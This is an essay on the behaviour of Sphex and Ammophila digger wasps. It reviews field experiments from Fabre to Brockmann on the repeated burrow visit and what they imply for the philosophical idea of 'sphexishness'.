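# The digger wasp routine and the idea of sphexishness

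## The wasp, her nest and the story told about her

A digger wasp is a solitary wasp that digs a burrow and stocks it with paralysed insects for her larvae to eat. The genus *Sphex* has more than 130 living species, whose females hunt crickets, grasshoppers and related insects; females of the genus *Ammophila* hunt mostly caterpillars. Philosophers and cognitive scientists know these wasps chiefly for a pause of a few seconds at the mouth of the burrow. When the wasp brings prey home, she leaves it outside, goes in alone, then comes back out and takes the prey in. If someone moves the prey while she is inside, she may fetch it back and go in alone again, and according to a well-known story she will do this for ever. The word "sphexish" comes from that story and describes behaviour that looks intelligent but is a fixed routine, which the creature doesn't notice it is following. Writers on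 the mind have drawn lessons from the wasp about consciousness, free will and computers.

### Nest and prey

"Solitary" means each female nests alone, with no workers to help her, though she may have neighbours. The French naturalist Jean-Henri Fabre described groups of ten or twenty yellow-winged Sphex wasps (*Sphex flavipennis*), sometimes more, digging side by side in sandy, sunny ground in *The Hunting Wasps* (Fabre, 1916), an English translation of essays he began to publish in 1879. The adults emerge at the end of July, feed at flowers through August and nest in September. A burrow takes a few hours to dig. A level passage two or three inches long leads to a bend, and from there the tunnel slopes down another two or three inches to an oval cell. When the wasp has filled the cell with crickets and laid an egg in it, she walls it up and digs another beside it. Most burrows have three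 cells by the time she finishes. Fabre estimated from dissections that a female has about thirty eggs to lay, so she needs about ten burrows and can spend two or three days at most on each.

The crickets in the cells are alive. To watch the stinging up close, Fabre stole a wasp's cricket at the burrow and left an unhurt one in its place. The wasp threw it on its back, held down its hind legs and stung it under the neck, then in the joint between the front two segments of the thorax, then further back towards the abdomen. A separate nerve centre controls each of a cricket's three pairs of legs, and Fabre concluded that each sting disables one of these centres. Afterwards the cricket cannot walk or kick, but its antennae still stir and its abdomen heaves now and then.

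An earlier entomologist, Léon Dufour, had taken the stored prey of a beetle-hunting wasp for dead and supposed that the venom acted as a preservative. Fabre showed otherwise by starving bush-crickets of the genus *Ephippiger*, the prey of another species, the Languedocian Sphex. Without food and in the dark, an uninjured one died in five days, while one that the wasp had stung kept waving its antennae for seventeen days and died on the eighteenth. He fed two more stung insects drops of sugar and water from a straw, and they lived for twenty-one and forty days. He reasoned that a paralysed insect uses up its reserves slowly because it hardly moves. He tested only one or two animals in each condition, but the difference in survival is large, and it agrees with his observation that paralysed crickets stayed fresh in glass tubes for a month and a half.

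The larva needs that time. The mother lays her egg across the breast of one cricket, close to the wounds, where the cricket no longer flinches at a touch. The egg hatches after three or four days. The larva spends six or seven days on the first cricket and finishes the others within ten to twelve days of starting to eat. An unstung cricket would shake the larva off, or would starve and rot before the larva finished eating. The mother sees none of this, because once she has laid the egg she sweeps sand back down the passage and packs it with bits of gravel. She leaves for good after the last cell.

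Species differ in whether they hunt or dig first. The Languedocian Sphex catches her prey and then digs a burrow near it, with a single cell for a single insect. The white-edged Sphex (*Sphex albisecta*) digs first and puts one locust into one cell. Any statement about what "the Sphex wasp" does therefore generalises about animals with somewhat different habits.

### The steps at the entrance

The yellow-winged Sphex walks the last stretch to her burrow astride the cricket, holding one of its antennae in her mandibles. She sets it down with its antennae touching the mouth of the burrow and descends alone. A few seconds later her head appears at the entrance, and she takes hold of the antennae and drags the cricket down. She provides three or four crickets for each of thirty or so eggs, so she must go through these steps about a hundred times in a month, even if nobody interferes.

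The wasp's first trip down the burrow, without the cricket, is called the inspection visit. The name is a guess about the trip's purpose, and Fabre, who called it a "domiciliary visit", was not sure the guess was right. The tunnel is wide enough for the wasp to drag the cricket straight in, as several other hunting wasps do with their prey. Dufour's beetle-hunter puts her prey down for a moment, as the Sphex does, but then backs into the burrow and pulls the beetle after her. Why does a Sphex go down alone first?

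Fabre suspected that the wasp checks her burrow for intruders. Checking does not protect against the parasitic flies that wait near the nests, because they lay their eggs on the prey and do not enter the burrow. If anything, leaving a cricket unattended at the entrance makes it an easier target for them. Fabre's best evidence came from a smaller wasp, *Tachytes nigra*, which he saw closing a burrow in the middle of a Sphex colony while a Sphex, apparently the owner, rushed at it and retreated. In the burrow he found a cell with four crickets, far more than a *Tachytes* larva would eat. If such thefts are common, it makes sense for a wasp to look inside before she drags in a heavy cricket. But Fabre saw this happen only once, and he offered the idea only as a suspicion.

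### Moving the cricket

While the wasp was below, Fabre moved the cricket a few inches away from the hole. She came up, looked around, saw it, and brought it back to the entrance. She could then either drag the cricket in or leave it there and go down alone again.

In *The Sphex story*, a history of the anecdote, the philosopher Keijzer (2013) named this procedure the cricket test, a name that also covers trials with caterpillars and grasshoppers. The experimenter moves the prey during the inspection visit, records whether the wasp repeats the visit, and if she does, moves the prey again. A wasp that takes the prey in without another visit has broken the loop. If she keeps repeating the visit, the trial ends when the experimenter gives up, as Fabre did with one wasp after forty displacements, and the number of repetitions recorded is only a minimum.

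The Sphex story is the popular version of the test. In it, the wasp at first seems admirable, because she digs, hunts, paralyses and stores as if she were planning for her young. Then someone moves the cricket a few inches. She drags it back to the entrance and goes to check the burrow, and however often this is repeated, she never takes the cricket straight in. Her apparent forethought is, in the story, a mechanism that anyone can restart by moving the cricket. Most philosophers who tell the story got it, directly or second-hand, from a 1963 book on the brain by the engineer Dean Wooldridge.

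*Sphex* is the classical Greek word for a wasp. In *Sphexish*, a short note on the history of the adjective, Quinion (2011) traced the adjective to a 1982 column in *Scientific American* by the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter. Hofstadter introduced the idea in *Sphex*, where he proposed "sphexishness" as the name for the quality the wasp displays and "antisphexishness" for its opposite, which he tied to consciousness. To call behaviour sphexish is therefore to say both that it runs the same way when circumstances call for something else and that the creature is unaware of this. An observer can see that the behaviour stays the same but has to infer that the creature is unaware.

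### Instinct, fixed action patterns and comprehension

Instinct is behaviour that an animal performs without having learned it. Fabre thought it almost never failed within the animal's ordinary routine but was useless outside it. In the 1930s the biologists Konrad Lorenz and Nikolaas Tinbergen made the idea more precise. *Innate releasing mechanisms and fixed action patterns* recounts that Lorenz described a kind of filter in the nervous system that picks out a few relevant stimuli from all the sensory messages. A stimulus that passes the filter releases a ready-made piece of behaviour.

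That piece of behaviour is a fixed action pattern. *Information Theory Opens New Dimensions in Experimental Studies of Animal Behaviour* defines this as a complex act in which unlearned movements follow one another in a specific order. An external stimulus triggers the act and the animal's motivation influences it, but feedback has relatively little effect once it is under way. *Simplification, Innateness, and the Absorption of Meaning from Context* describes the usual example, the greylag goose. A goose that sees an egg beside her nest stretches out her neck, puts her beak over the egg and rolls it in, with small sideways movements to keep it from slipping. If somebody removes the egg halfway through, she continues the rolling motion all the way to the nest and goes through the motion of tucking the egg under her.

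Unlike the goose, the wasp in the cricket test adjusts much of what she does in response to feedback. When the cricket is missing, she looks for it, finds it and brings it back instead of continuing the routine without it. If the Sphex story is true, the order of her steps is still fixed, and she goes below each time she lays a cricket at the door, even if she has just been down. Biologists also use a looser term, "modal action pattern", for sequences that keep a standard form but vary between individuals. Whether this term suits the wasp's routine better depends on how much the wasps vary.

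Comprehension is a separate matter. It means understanding what an action is for, and an animal shows it by adjusting the action when the purpose has already been achieved or has become impossible. Suppose that the inspection visit serves to make sure that the burrow is clear. If a wasp that has just found it clear understood this, she would now take the cricket in. People who tell the Sphex story reason in this way, usually without spelling it out, and their reasoning depends on the supposition about purpose as much as on what the wasp does. The fact that the routine is inborn does not settle whether she understands it, because an animal could inherit a sequence of actions and still leave out a step that had become pointless.

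### Three claims in one story

The Sphex story combines three claims that need different kinds of support. One is the behavioural claim that wasps always repeat the inspection visit when somebody moves the prey. The philosopher Matthew Elton, whom Keijzer quotes, put it in this general form when he wrote that an experimenter can catch out all Sphex wasps. This claim can be tested by observation. A single wasp that breaks the loop is enough to make "always" false, but finding out how often wasps do so, and after how many displacements, would require observing many more.

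Some also claim that a wasp that repeats the visit does not understand what she is doing. Ruth Millikan, in a passage that Keijzer reproduces, wrote that the wasp seems not to understand the purpose of her activity well enough to know when she has achieved it. Peter Carruthers, whom Keijzer also quotes, wrote that she appears to have no conception of the overall goal of the sequence. Neither could observe this lack of understanding directly. They inferred it from the repetition, and the inference depends on assumptions about what the visit is for and what else might prompt a second one. If Fabre was right about intruders, for instance, the wasp might have reason to check a burrow again after leaving it unguarded to fetch her cricket. Whether she does would depend on how long she was away and how many thieves were about, and the people who retell the story leave out both details.

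People also use the story to judge other systems, including machines. Wooldridge compared the wasp's routine to subroutines in a computer's memory, and the philosopher Daniel Dennett asked whether human beings might be sphexish too, only less obviously. The argument is that if a system does well in ordinary conditions but repeats itself senselessly when someone changes one detail, its earlier success did not come from understanding. This too is an inference, and it goes further than the one about the wasp. It assumes that the conclusion about the wasp is correct and that the same failure has the same explanation in a creature or machine built quite differently. It could be wrong even if every Sphex wasp ever tested had kept repeating the routine for as long as the experiment lasted.

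## Fabre's and the Peckhams' trials in the field

Fabre tried the cricket test on yellow-winged Sphex wasps at three sites over two seasons. Some wasps kept repeating the visit and others did not. The first wasp was still repeating it when he gave up after moving her cricket forty times. He then tested other wasps in the same colony, and all of them were just as persistent. He doesn't say how many he tested or how many times he moved each one's cricket, so the famous figure of forty comes from a single wasp.

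The result bothered him. He wondered whether an insect follows a tendency that no circumstances can alter, and whether it can learn anything from experience. The next year he went back to the same ground, where a new generation was digging, repeated the trial, and got the same result.

Fabre then found another colony some distance away. The first wasp he describes there repeated the visit two or three times, then straddled the cricket, took its antennae in her mandibles and dragged it straight into the burrow. Her neighbours did the same, some sooner and some later. Fabre remarked that he was now the one being fooled. The next day he tried again in another place, and the trick fooled the wasps every time. He called this last colony a village of Boeotians, after the Greeks whom the Athenians mocked as slow-witted.

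### Inheritance, thieves and the purpose of the visit

Young Sphex wasps dig where their parents dug, so a colony is roughly a family line. Fabre therefore guessed that the wasps inherit their cleverness or dullness. He wrote that some tribes are sharper than others, apparently because their elders were, and that intellect differs by province among wasps as it does among people.

Fabre's guess fits what he saw, but so do other explanations. The one colony he tested in two successive years gave the same result both times. The second generation lived on the same ground as its parents, however, so something about that ground could have encouraged repeated visits in both years. Slope, soil and the number of thieves could all differ between sites. To separate the effects of descent and place, Fabre would have had to raise the young of one colony on the site of another. He may also have moved the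 cricket a little differently on different days, since "a few inches" is the only measurement he gives.

Fabre thought the most likely purpose of the visit was to look for intruders, and he suspected other wasps of stealing crickets from the Sphex. He had seen a smaller wasp, *Tachytes nigra*, closing a burrow that seemed to belong to a Sphex. He had also met this species several times dragging a cricket by one antenna. It wandered about the ruts in the road as though looking for a burrow, and he had seen it abandon its cricket on a rubbish heap. He had never seen it dig. He wondered whether it had stolen these crickets while they lay unguarded at the entrance to a Sphex's burrow. He suspected a second species, *Tachytes obsoleta*, on weaker evidence, since he had only once caught it with a cricket of the kind a Sphex would take. He did not suspect a third, *Tachytes tarsina*, because he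 had watched it catch its own prey and dig its own cells.

If these suspicions are right, every repeated visit exposes the cricket to the same thieves the wasp may be checking for. Fabre could not measure that risk or the benefit of a second look. He wrote that he despaired of ever knowing whether the wasps had some other purpose in going down first, so he could not say whether the fortieth visit was as pointless as it looked.

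### Prey without handles

The displacement trials were part of a wider argument. In a chapter called "The Ignorance of Instinct", Fabre set out to show that a wasp who does her ordinary work superbly is helpless when someone changes a detail of it. While a Languedocian Sphex was dragging a bush-cricket by its antennae, he cut them off with scissors. She took hold of a stump, hardly a millimetre long, and went on pulling. He cut the stumps level with the skull, and she gripped one of the palps, the small feelers beside the mouth, and continued. At the burrow she left the bush-cricket outside and went in. Fabre removed all its palps and put it down half a yard away.

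When the wasp came back to the bush-cricket, she found nothing on its head to hold. She looked at the head from above, from below and from either side. Then she tried to grab the whole skull, but her mandibles would not open wide enough and slipped off. After several attempts she moved aside and started cleaning herself, which Fabre had learned to read as a sign that a wasp is giving up. The bush-cricket still had six legs and an ovipositor, the long egg-laying blade at the tail, all slender enough to grip. Fabre held a leg under her mandibles, then the tip of the ovipositor, and she refused both. Thinking his presence might be upsetting her, he went for a walk. Two hours later the wasp was gone, the burrow was open and the bush-cricket lay where he had put it. He concluded that she could not understand that a leg could serve instead of an antenna.

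This trial involved one wasp, who solved the problem twice before she failed. Her routine evidently did not require an antenna, since a palp would do, but it did seem to require something thin attached to the head. Fabre assumed that she left because she could not think of pulling a leg, but she might have left because the mutilated insect kept changing and she no longer recognized it as prey. He could have offered her an intact bush-cricket at the end to find out whether she had given up only on finding a handle or on the whole task.

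### Closing an empty burrow

In another trial, Fabre waited until a Languedocian Sphex had stored her bush-cricket, laid her egg on it and begun to fill the entrance. He pushed her aside, cleared the passage with a knife and took out the prey with the egg on its breast. The wasp stayed beside him throughout. When he moved away, she went into the open burrow, remained inside for a few moments, then came out and went back to closing it. She swept dust backwards into the passage, added grains of sand one at a time and packed the mixture with her forehead and mandibles until the entrance was solidly blocked, then flew away.

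Fabre thought the Sphex might have sealed the burrow to protect the chamber until she returned with new prey. Some *Ammophila* wasps do lay a flat stone over an unfinished burrow when they go hunting. But the Sphex had built a much more solid barrier, with layers of dust and gravel all the way down the passage, and her species normally digs a new burrow near each new catch. To test his explanation, Fabre left the burrow alone for nearly a week. When he returned, it was still closed and contained no food, egg or larva.

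Fabre extended the cricket test to the white-edged Sphex, which hunts locusts, and got a similar result. When he pushed the locust back while the wasp was below, she fetched it and went down alone, as the yellow-winged Sphex had done. He says that each wasp was equally obstinate, but again doesn't say how many he tested or how many times he moved the prey. After moving one wasp's locust several times, he took it away altogether. She came up, searched for a long time, went back into the burrow and came out again. Then she permanently sealed the shaft with dust and gravel, although she had never put anything in it.

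These two trials are better evidence that the wasp lacks comprehension than forty repeated visits are. A second look into a burrow could still find an intruder, but sealing a chamber with no egg in it does nothing for any larva, and the wasp had been inside just before she sealed it. A wasp may be unable to detect an empty cell in the dark, in which case she would be ignorant of the facts rather than the purpose. Fabre did not believe this of an animal so exact in her stinging, and assumed she knew the cell was empty. He gives a single case for each species.

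Fabre argued that in both cases each act triggers the next, so a wasp that has hunted and laid her egg must then close the burrow, whatever has happened to its contents. His white-edged Sphex had not yet laid, so in her case the catch and the journey home must have been enough to trigger the closing.

Fabre suspected the same fault in the yellow-winged Sphex, but he could not test it in the same way, because she puts several cells in one burrow and may return to work on the others after closing an empty one. His evidence was that most finished cells held four crickets, but some held three or even two. When he reared larvae by hand, those from poorly stocked cells readily ate up to four crickets, then refused or barely touched a fifth. He also found paralysed crickets that had slid to the foot of the banks where the wasps nested and been lost. He inferred that the wasp closes a cell after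 a set number of hunting trips, without keeping count of the crickets that reach it. The inference is reasonable, but he never watched a wasp lose crickets and then close an understocked cell.

Some of the wasps Fabre watched did not follow a strict chain of acts, because what they did next depended on the prey as well as on what they had just done. In August 1878 he took a paralysed bush-cricket from a Languedocian Sphex who was already dragging it home and gave her a live female in exchange. She stung it, although she had already finished that step, and did the same when he swapped it for another. Then he offered her a male, which her species does not store. She went up to him three or four times, walked round him and flew off without stinging him. Another Languedocian Sphex stopped hauling when her victim clutched at blades of grass, and squeezed its brain through the neck with her mandibles,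 which made it limp for the rest of the journey.

The wasps in the cricket test adjust to what they find in the same way, up to a point. They notice that the prey has moved and go and get it. The white-edged Sphex makes repeated visits even without an experimenter. Within a few feet of home she often drops her locust, runs to the burrow, puts her head in, runs back, drags the locust a little nearer and drops it again to take another look. Fabre could see the use of one such trip but not of the rest, and he wondered whether she forgot each visit as soon as she had made it. On sloping ground the locust sometimes rolled to the bottom while she was away. She had to search for it and haul it up, and then she might leave it on the same slope again. Wasps therefore sometimes lose their prey during visits in ordinary life, so having to fetch it back and start again in the cricket test is not wholly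 new to them.

### The verdict on the cleverer colonies

When Fabre summed up these experiments, he returned to the colony that had defeated his trick. He wrote that some strong-minded families of yellow-winged Sphex see through it after a few disappointments, but he called them a minority of "revolutionaries" and the majority "mulish conservatives". He could not say whether the locust-hunting species also varied from district to district.

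As Keijzer points out, Fabre never explains why he took the persistent wasps for the normal case. His only evidence for a majority seems to be that two of his three yellow-winged colonies persisted, one of them in two successive years. The conclusion suited his general view of instinct, and he closed the chapter by writing that experience cannot modify an insect's faculties. In his earlier chapter, however, he had described wasps that changed their method after two or three disappointments, and had said that such observations corrected his "too absolute" view.

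### One American wasp

George and Elizabeth Peckham were American entomologists who began studying solitary wasps because they had read Fabre. In 1898 they published their first long account, *On the Instincts and Habits of the Solitary Wasps*, as a bulletin of the Wisconsin Geological and Natural History Survey. It has a chapter on the great golden digger, *Sphex ichneumoneus*, which stores grasshoppers. Keijzer traces their cricket test on this species to a two-page paper of 1900 and a popular book of 1905. The test comes at the very end of the book.

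They tested one female over four days. On the first day they let her bring in a grasshopper undisturbed, to learn her usual procedure. She landed with it about six inches from the nest, ran into the burrow and out again, and carried the grasshopper to the entrance. Then, although no one had interfered, she went down a second time, head first, turned round inside, came up and pulled it in.

On the second day the Peckhams moved the grasshopper back five or six inches while the wasp was below. She returned it to the entrance and went down again, four times in all. When she found it displaced for the fifth time, she seized it by the head and backed straight down the burrow with it. On the third day, after they had moved it four times, she took it in walking forwards. On the fourth day she put the grasshopper back at the door and ran inside seven times before she dragged it in, backwards again.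 The exact counts are uncertain by one because the Peckhams sometimes counted displacements and sometimes visits, but on each of the three days the wasp eventually stopped repeating the routine and took the grasshopper in.

This result was enough to disprove the claim that all Sphex wasps repeat the visit forever, though Fabre's second colony had arguably already done so. The Peckhams also credited the wasp with intelligence. They thought she preferred her old way of doing things but could vary it when circumstances changed. They defined instinct as complex acts that all members of the same sex and race perform in a similar manner before they have any experience, and intelligence as conscious action that experience can modify to some degree. They classed the visit itself as instinct and, like Fabre, said that its place in the sequence never varies under natural conditions.

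The Peckhams' observations fit only part of their definition. The wasp modified her behaviour during each trial, but they recorded no evidence of whether she did so consciously. There is also no sign that she carried a lesson over from one day to the next, since she was slowest to break the loop on the last day, when she had had the most practice, though three trials are too few to make much of that. Her urge to go below may weaken a little each time she acts on it within a short period, then recover overnight. Such a wasp would break the loop without understanding anything about burrows or grasshoppers. Alternatively, she may have worked out afresh each day that another visit was unnecessary. The Peckhams' counts cannot distinguish between these explanations.

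### Fixed instinct against variation

Fabre and the Peckhams also disagreed about where instincts come from. According to Keijzer, Fabre believed that God had created each species together with its behaviour, and used his studies of insects to argue against evolution. Darwin still admired him and called him an "inimitable observer". In the preface to *Insect life* (1901), an earlier English translation of Fabre's work, David Sharp praised his patience but complained that he drew conclusions too quickly, and described his position as "a determined refusal to recognise evolution as a legitimate idea". Sharp nonetheless considered him a useful corrective to naturalists who thought that saying "Natural Selection" was enough to explain something.

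Fabre argued that the hunting wasp's sting was too precise to have evolved. If the wasp misses her prey's nerve centres, he reasoned, the prey will struggle and destroy the egg or the young larva. If she does too much damage, the prey will die and rot before the larva has finished eating. A clumsy ancestor would therefore have left no descendants, so he concluded that the instinct must have been perfect from the beginning.

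The Peckhams replied that the wasps were not precise. They had studied *Ammophila*, the same genus of caterpillar-hunters on which Fabre rested much of his case, and in a passage that Keijzer quotes they reported "variability in every particular". The wasps differed in the shape of the nest, in how they dug it, in whether they closed it when they left, and in how they stung their prey. Some caterpillars could still rear and wriggle violently after being stung, and others died almost at once. The larvae survived in both cases, because the egg was attached firmly enough to stay on a moving caterpillar and the larva could eat a decomposing one without apparent harm. If larvae can tolerate such a range of results, an ancestor with an imperfect sting could have left offspring, and natural selection could then have improved the sting. The Peckhams worked from nine wasps and fifteen caterpillars,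 which is enough to counter Fabre's argument because he had claimed that even a small slip was fatal.

Fabre himself had seen wasps do imperfect work. He once took three limp crickets from the burrow of a yellow-winged Sphex and kept them in a flask for nearly three weeks. Two went mouldy, and the third recovered the use of its antennae, mouthparts and first two pairs of legs. He attributed this to the wasp's occasional clumsiness and did not connect it with his argument about extinction.

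Fabre's explanation of the clever colonies was still more awkward for him. If cunning passes from parent to offspring, and some family lines have more of it than others, then instinct varies within a species and the variation is heritable. Those are two of the three conditions for natural selection, and the third is that the variation affects how many young survive. The Peckhams cited his remarks about the revolutionary minority and asked, rhetorically, whether the strong-minded few do not always decide the future of a race. But nobody had shown that breaking the loop leaves a wasp with more offspring. It might do so on a steep bank, where crickets slide away while the wasp is inside her burrow. Where thieving wasps are common, the extra look inside might be worth the time it takes.

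The cricket test could not have settled the larger dispute over evolution. Natural selection can produce a rigid routine if it works well enough in the conditions the animals usually meet, so forty repeated visits are consistent with Darwinism. A creator could equally well have made wasps that adapt to a displaced cricket. The part of the dispute that bore on evolution was the heritable variation that Fabre suggested and the Peckhams needed, and studying it would have required comparing many wasps of known parentage.

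### How often, and why

Fabre and the Peckhams established that some wasps break the loop within a few displacements and that at least one did not do so in forty. Neither outcome depends on a delicate measurement, and one reason to trust Fabre's result is that it counted against his own opinions. It is much harder to estimate from their reports how often wasps break the loop. The Peckhams tested one wasp, and Fabre neither marked his wasps nor stated how many he tested in each colony, so a reader cannot tell how many different animals he meant by "all the Sphex-wasps on whom I cared to experiment".

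The number of displacements matters as much as the number of wasps. If the Peckhams had stopped after the sixth visit on their last day, they would have recorded a wasp that never changed its routine. Fabre says where he stopped for only one of his persistent wasps. Some of the others, including those in the third colony, might have taken the cricket in at the eighth or twentieth attempt. The two kinds of colony might then differ only in how long their wasps take to change, and readers could not tell this from what he published.

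The causes are hard to isolate because Fabre's colonies differed from one another in more than ancestry, and the Peckhams' wasp differed from all of them in species, prey and country. Neither Fabre nor the Peckhams changed the distance, direction or slope while holding the rest constant. Later observers marked individual wasps and moved the prey to fixed positions, so they could count both kinds of outcome.

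## Systematic experiments on the repeated visit

From the 1930s, biologists who studied digger wasps marked them with paint, so they knew which wasp they were watching and what she had done before. *Waarnemingen over de levenswijze van de kleine rupsendooder (Ammophila campestris Jur.)*, a Dutch account of a small caterpillar-hunting wasp, describes this method as used on a heath in 1936 and 1937. The observers netted each wasp while she was working at a nest, painted spots on her thorax and set her down. With practice they could do this gently enough that she went straight back to work. They varied the colour, number and position of the spots to tell about ten wasps apart. They watched a strip of ground six metres by one from eight in the morning until six in the evening.

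At least four studies repeated the cricket test between 1941 and 1985. The figures here for all four come from Keijzer's summary of their results.

### Twenty repeats in a caterpillar hunter

Tinbergen's student G. P. Baerends and his future wife studied the same species that the Dutch observers had watched. In *Fortpflanzungsverhalten und Orientierung der Grabwespe Ammophila campestris Jur*, Baerends (1941) called the wasp *Ammophila campestris*, but biologists later renamed it *Ammophila adriaansei*.

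Her routine differs from that of a Sphex. According to the *Waarnemingen*, the nest is a single chamber about three centimetres below the surface. She stocks it with five to ten caterpillars over several days and plugs the entrance with sand and small clods after each delivery. She carries each caterpillar in her jaws, which she also needs to open the nest, so she has to put it down when she arrives. She removes the plug, goes down head first and often clears more sand out of the chamber. Then she comes out backwards, turns round until the tip of her abdomen is over the hole, takes hold of the caterpillar and backs in with it.

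Baerends moved the caterpillar while the wasp was below. She fetched it, put it down, dug and went in again, and he could make her do this up to twenty times. Keijzer reports that she eventually stopped digging and going in alone. She let go of the caterpillar just long enough to turn round, then seized it again and backed into the nest. She had dropped the steps that were unnecessary with the nest already open and kept the turn, which she still needed. A wasp that understood the routine would drop the same steps, though presumably after fewer repetitions.

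Baerends explained both the repetition and its end by a hierarchy of internal states, which he called *Stimmungen* (German for "moods"). An animal in one of these states performs only the actions that belong to that state. When something interrupts a wasp in the state of "drawing in the caterpillar", she tends to repeat the usual sequence, but she can switch to another action that belongs to the same state. This state is low in the hierarchy, so few other actions are available to her and she takes a long time to switch.

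This account is hard to test because it allows for either outcome and does not predict how many repeats should come before the switch. Three or forty would have fitted it as well as twenty. Baerends concluded that digger wasps show both fixed and variable behaviour, but he thought much of the variation was only apparent, because a fixed response can produce different movements in different surroundings. He left the question to further research. His study became a classic mainly for its findings on how the wasp remembers what each of her nests needs.

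### Teschner's comparison of species

In 1959 Walter Teschner published a study whose German title means "Fixity and variability in the behaviour of digger wasps". He thought the early reports were too imprecise to settle the matter, and he doubted Baerends' view that fixity was the more general case. His own tests of *A. adriaansei* gave the same maximum of twenty repeats, but another species in the genus, *Ammophila sabulosa*, never repeated the visit more than three or four times.

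Teschner found that *A. sabulosa* females bring in their prey in two ways. Some go down head first, turn round inside, come up head first and pull the caterpillar in. Others come out backwards and turn round above ground, as *A. adriaansei* does. For a wasp that turns inside, the visit is also how she gets into position to pull, so even if she has just checked the burrow, she can't skip the visit without doing something new, which is turning at the entrance. A wasp that already turns above ground can skip the visit and turn as usual.

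Teschner complained that the older reports, including Fabre's, left it unclear whether the wasps used the visit to turn round. Fabre did write that the yellow-winged Sphex came back up head first, which suggests that she had turned round below. If so, his most persistent wasp may have gone down forty times partly because that was how she got into position to grasp the cricket.

Teschner also tested a single wasp of another species, *Podalonia affinis*, which turns inside the nest. The wasp repeated the visit fifteen times, then came up so quickly that she got hold of the caterpillar before Teschner could move it, which ended the trial. She still went below before taking the prey in, so she had not broken the loop. She may have sped up because the caterpillar kept disappearing, or just happened to be quick that time, and one trial is not enough to tell which.

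Another of Teschner's wasps, Wasp 91, had trouble with her prey without his interference. She had dug her nest on a steep sandy slope, where a caterpillar left at the entrance tends to slide away. She brought her caterpillar up to the nest six times, but each time she turned round and failed to catch hold of it in time. On the seventh attempt, she gripped it by the middle instead of the front end and dragged it up until it lay above the hole. She braked it with her legs while she turned, then grasped it and pulled it in.

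Teschner took this as evidence that some individuals can work out new ways to solve problems. The wasp certainly did more than drop a step, because she changed her grip, where she put the caterpillar and how she used her legs, and the changes worked together. But he saw this only once. She may have gripped the middle by accident and then responded to each slip as it happened. It would help to know whether she used the same method with her next caterpillar or went back to the method that had failed six times.

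### Brockmann's thirty-one wasps

The next two studies returned to the genus *Sphex*. In 1979 Ribi and Ribi described the habits of *Sphex cognatus*, an Australian species. The Australian Faunal Directory's *Species Sphex cognatus Smith, 1856* lists it as a hunter of katydids, which are relatives of crickets. Ribi and Ribi cited Fabre's claims about fixity and reported that their wasps also repeated the visit, but only "several times" before taking the prey straight into the hole. Keijzer gives no count of the wasps or the repeats, so their report is further evidence that *Sphex* wasps can break the loop but gives little indication of how soon they do it.

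The zoologist Jane Brockmann did the most thorough version of the test, as part of a five-year study published in 1985. She tested 31 females of the great golden digger, *Sphex ichneumoneus*, the same species as the Peckhams' single wasp. She used sixteen positions around the burrow, at 2, 4, 6 and 8 centimetres from the entrance in each of four directions at right angles. One of them was where the wasp herself had left the prey. Brockmann moved the prey to the other fifteen in random order, one for each visit, then put it back where the wasp had left it.

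The random order matters because, if Brockmann had started close to the burrow and worked outwards, a wasp that changed her behaviour late in the series might have been responding to either the greater distance or the number of times she had already been down. Keijzer does not say whether the wasps broke the loop more often at some distances than at others.

Of the 31 wasps, twelve (39 per cent) repeated the visit after all fifteen displacements. Ten (32 per cent) broke the loop by taking the prey in from one of the displaced positions. Five gave up looking for the prey, and four did not finish for other reasons. Neither persisting to the end nor breaking the loop was unusual.

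When the prey was back where the wasp had left it, she always pulled it in. Even wasps that had just repeated the visit fifteen times did so at once, so they were still able and inclined to take the next step. They had kept going back down because they found the prey in the wrong place.

The five wasps that gave up did what this species often does when prey disappears, though in the popular story the wasp never stops. Brockmann (1980), in *House Sparrows kleptoparasitize digger wasps*, described birds stealing katydids from great golden diggers. The wasp left after 80 per cent of the thefts. After the others, she flew in circles round the bird, which ignored her.

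Brockmann retested fourteen of the wasps. Four stayed in the loop and five broke out of it. Keijzer's summary does not account for the other five or compare each wasp's two results. That comparison would show whether some wasps are consistently more persistent than others, or whether the same wasp's persistence varies between tests.

Her series also ended after fifteen displacements, so the twelve wasps counted as persisting could include some that would have changed their behavior on the twentieth, as some of Baerends' wasps did.

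| Study | Species | Wasps tested | Repeats of the visit | How the trials ended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baerends, 1941 | *Ammophila adriaansei* | No count in Keijzer | Up to 20 | Wasp dropped the visit, turned above ground and backed in |
| Teschner, 1959 | *Ammophila adriaansei* | No count in Keijzer | Up to 20 | Wasp broke the loop |
| Teschner, 1959 | *Ammophila sabulosa* | No count in Keijzer | At most 3 or 4, whether the wasp turned inside or above ground | Wasp turned at the entrance and took the prey in |
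| Teschner, 1959 | *Podalonia affinis* | 1 | 15 | Wasp came up too fast for Teschner to move the prey |
| Ribi and Ribi, 1979 | *Sphex cognatus* | No count in Keijzer | "Several" | Wasp took the prey straight in |
| Brockmann, 1985, first test | *Sphex ichneumoneus* | 31 | 15 in the wasps that completed the series | 12 persisted, 10 broke the loop, 5 gave up, 4 did not finish |
| Brockmann, 1985, retest | *Sphex ichneumoneus* | 14 | No count in Keijzer | 4 persisted, 5 broke the loop, 5 unaccounted for |

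Persistence varies a good deal between species, even within *Ammophila*, and Brockmann found that it also varies between wasps of the same species. Wasps commonly repeat the visit several times, but endless repetition was not typical in any of these studies.

### Turning round and pulling the prey in

Brockmann thought that the wasp's going down again just after coming up was "almost certainly an adaptive response" to the danger of prey getting stuck. The Encyclopedia of Life describes the great golden digger's nest as a shaft with brood chambers at right angles to it, so the wasp has to get a large, long-legged insect round a corner. Brockmann wrote that prey can easily lodge in the nest if the wasp pulls it in backwards. It is safer for her to bring it in head first, by the antennae.

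This clearly explains why she brings the prey back to the entrance and lays it down carefully. It explains the trip below less directly, but Teschner's point about turning may help. A wasp inside the shaft with her head at the opening can reach the prey's antennae and pull it down after her. If someone has moved the prey out of reach, she has to come out to fetch it, which leaves her above ground and facing the wrong way. Going in and turning round puts her back where she can pull. On this reading, the second "inspection" may have little to do with inspecting anything. This reading also fits Brockmann's finding that wasps always took the prey in when it was in its usual place, since they could then pull it in without leaving the burrow.

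But a wasp can get into position without the visit. On two days the Peckhams' wasp, which was of the same species, went down the burrow backwards, dragging her grasshopper after her.

Teschner's results also count against the idea that wasps repeat the visit mainly because they need it to turn round. If they did, wasps that turn inside should persist longer than those that turn above ground, but his two groups of *A. sabulosa* had the same maximum of three or four repeats, although only one group needed the visit for turning. *A. adriaansei*, which repeated the visit up to twenty times, never turns round in the nest chamber, according to the *Waarnemingen*. So turning may explain why some wasps go down again, but it cannot explain the longest runs that Baerends and Teschner recorded.

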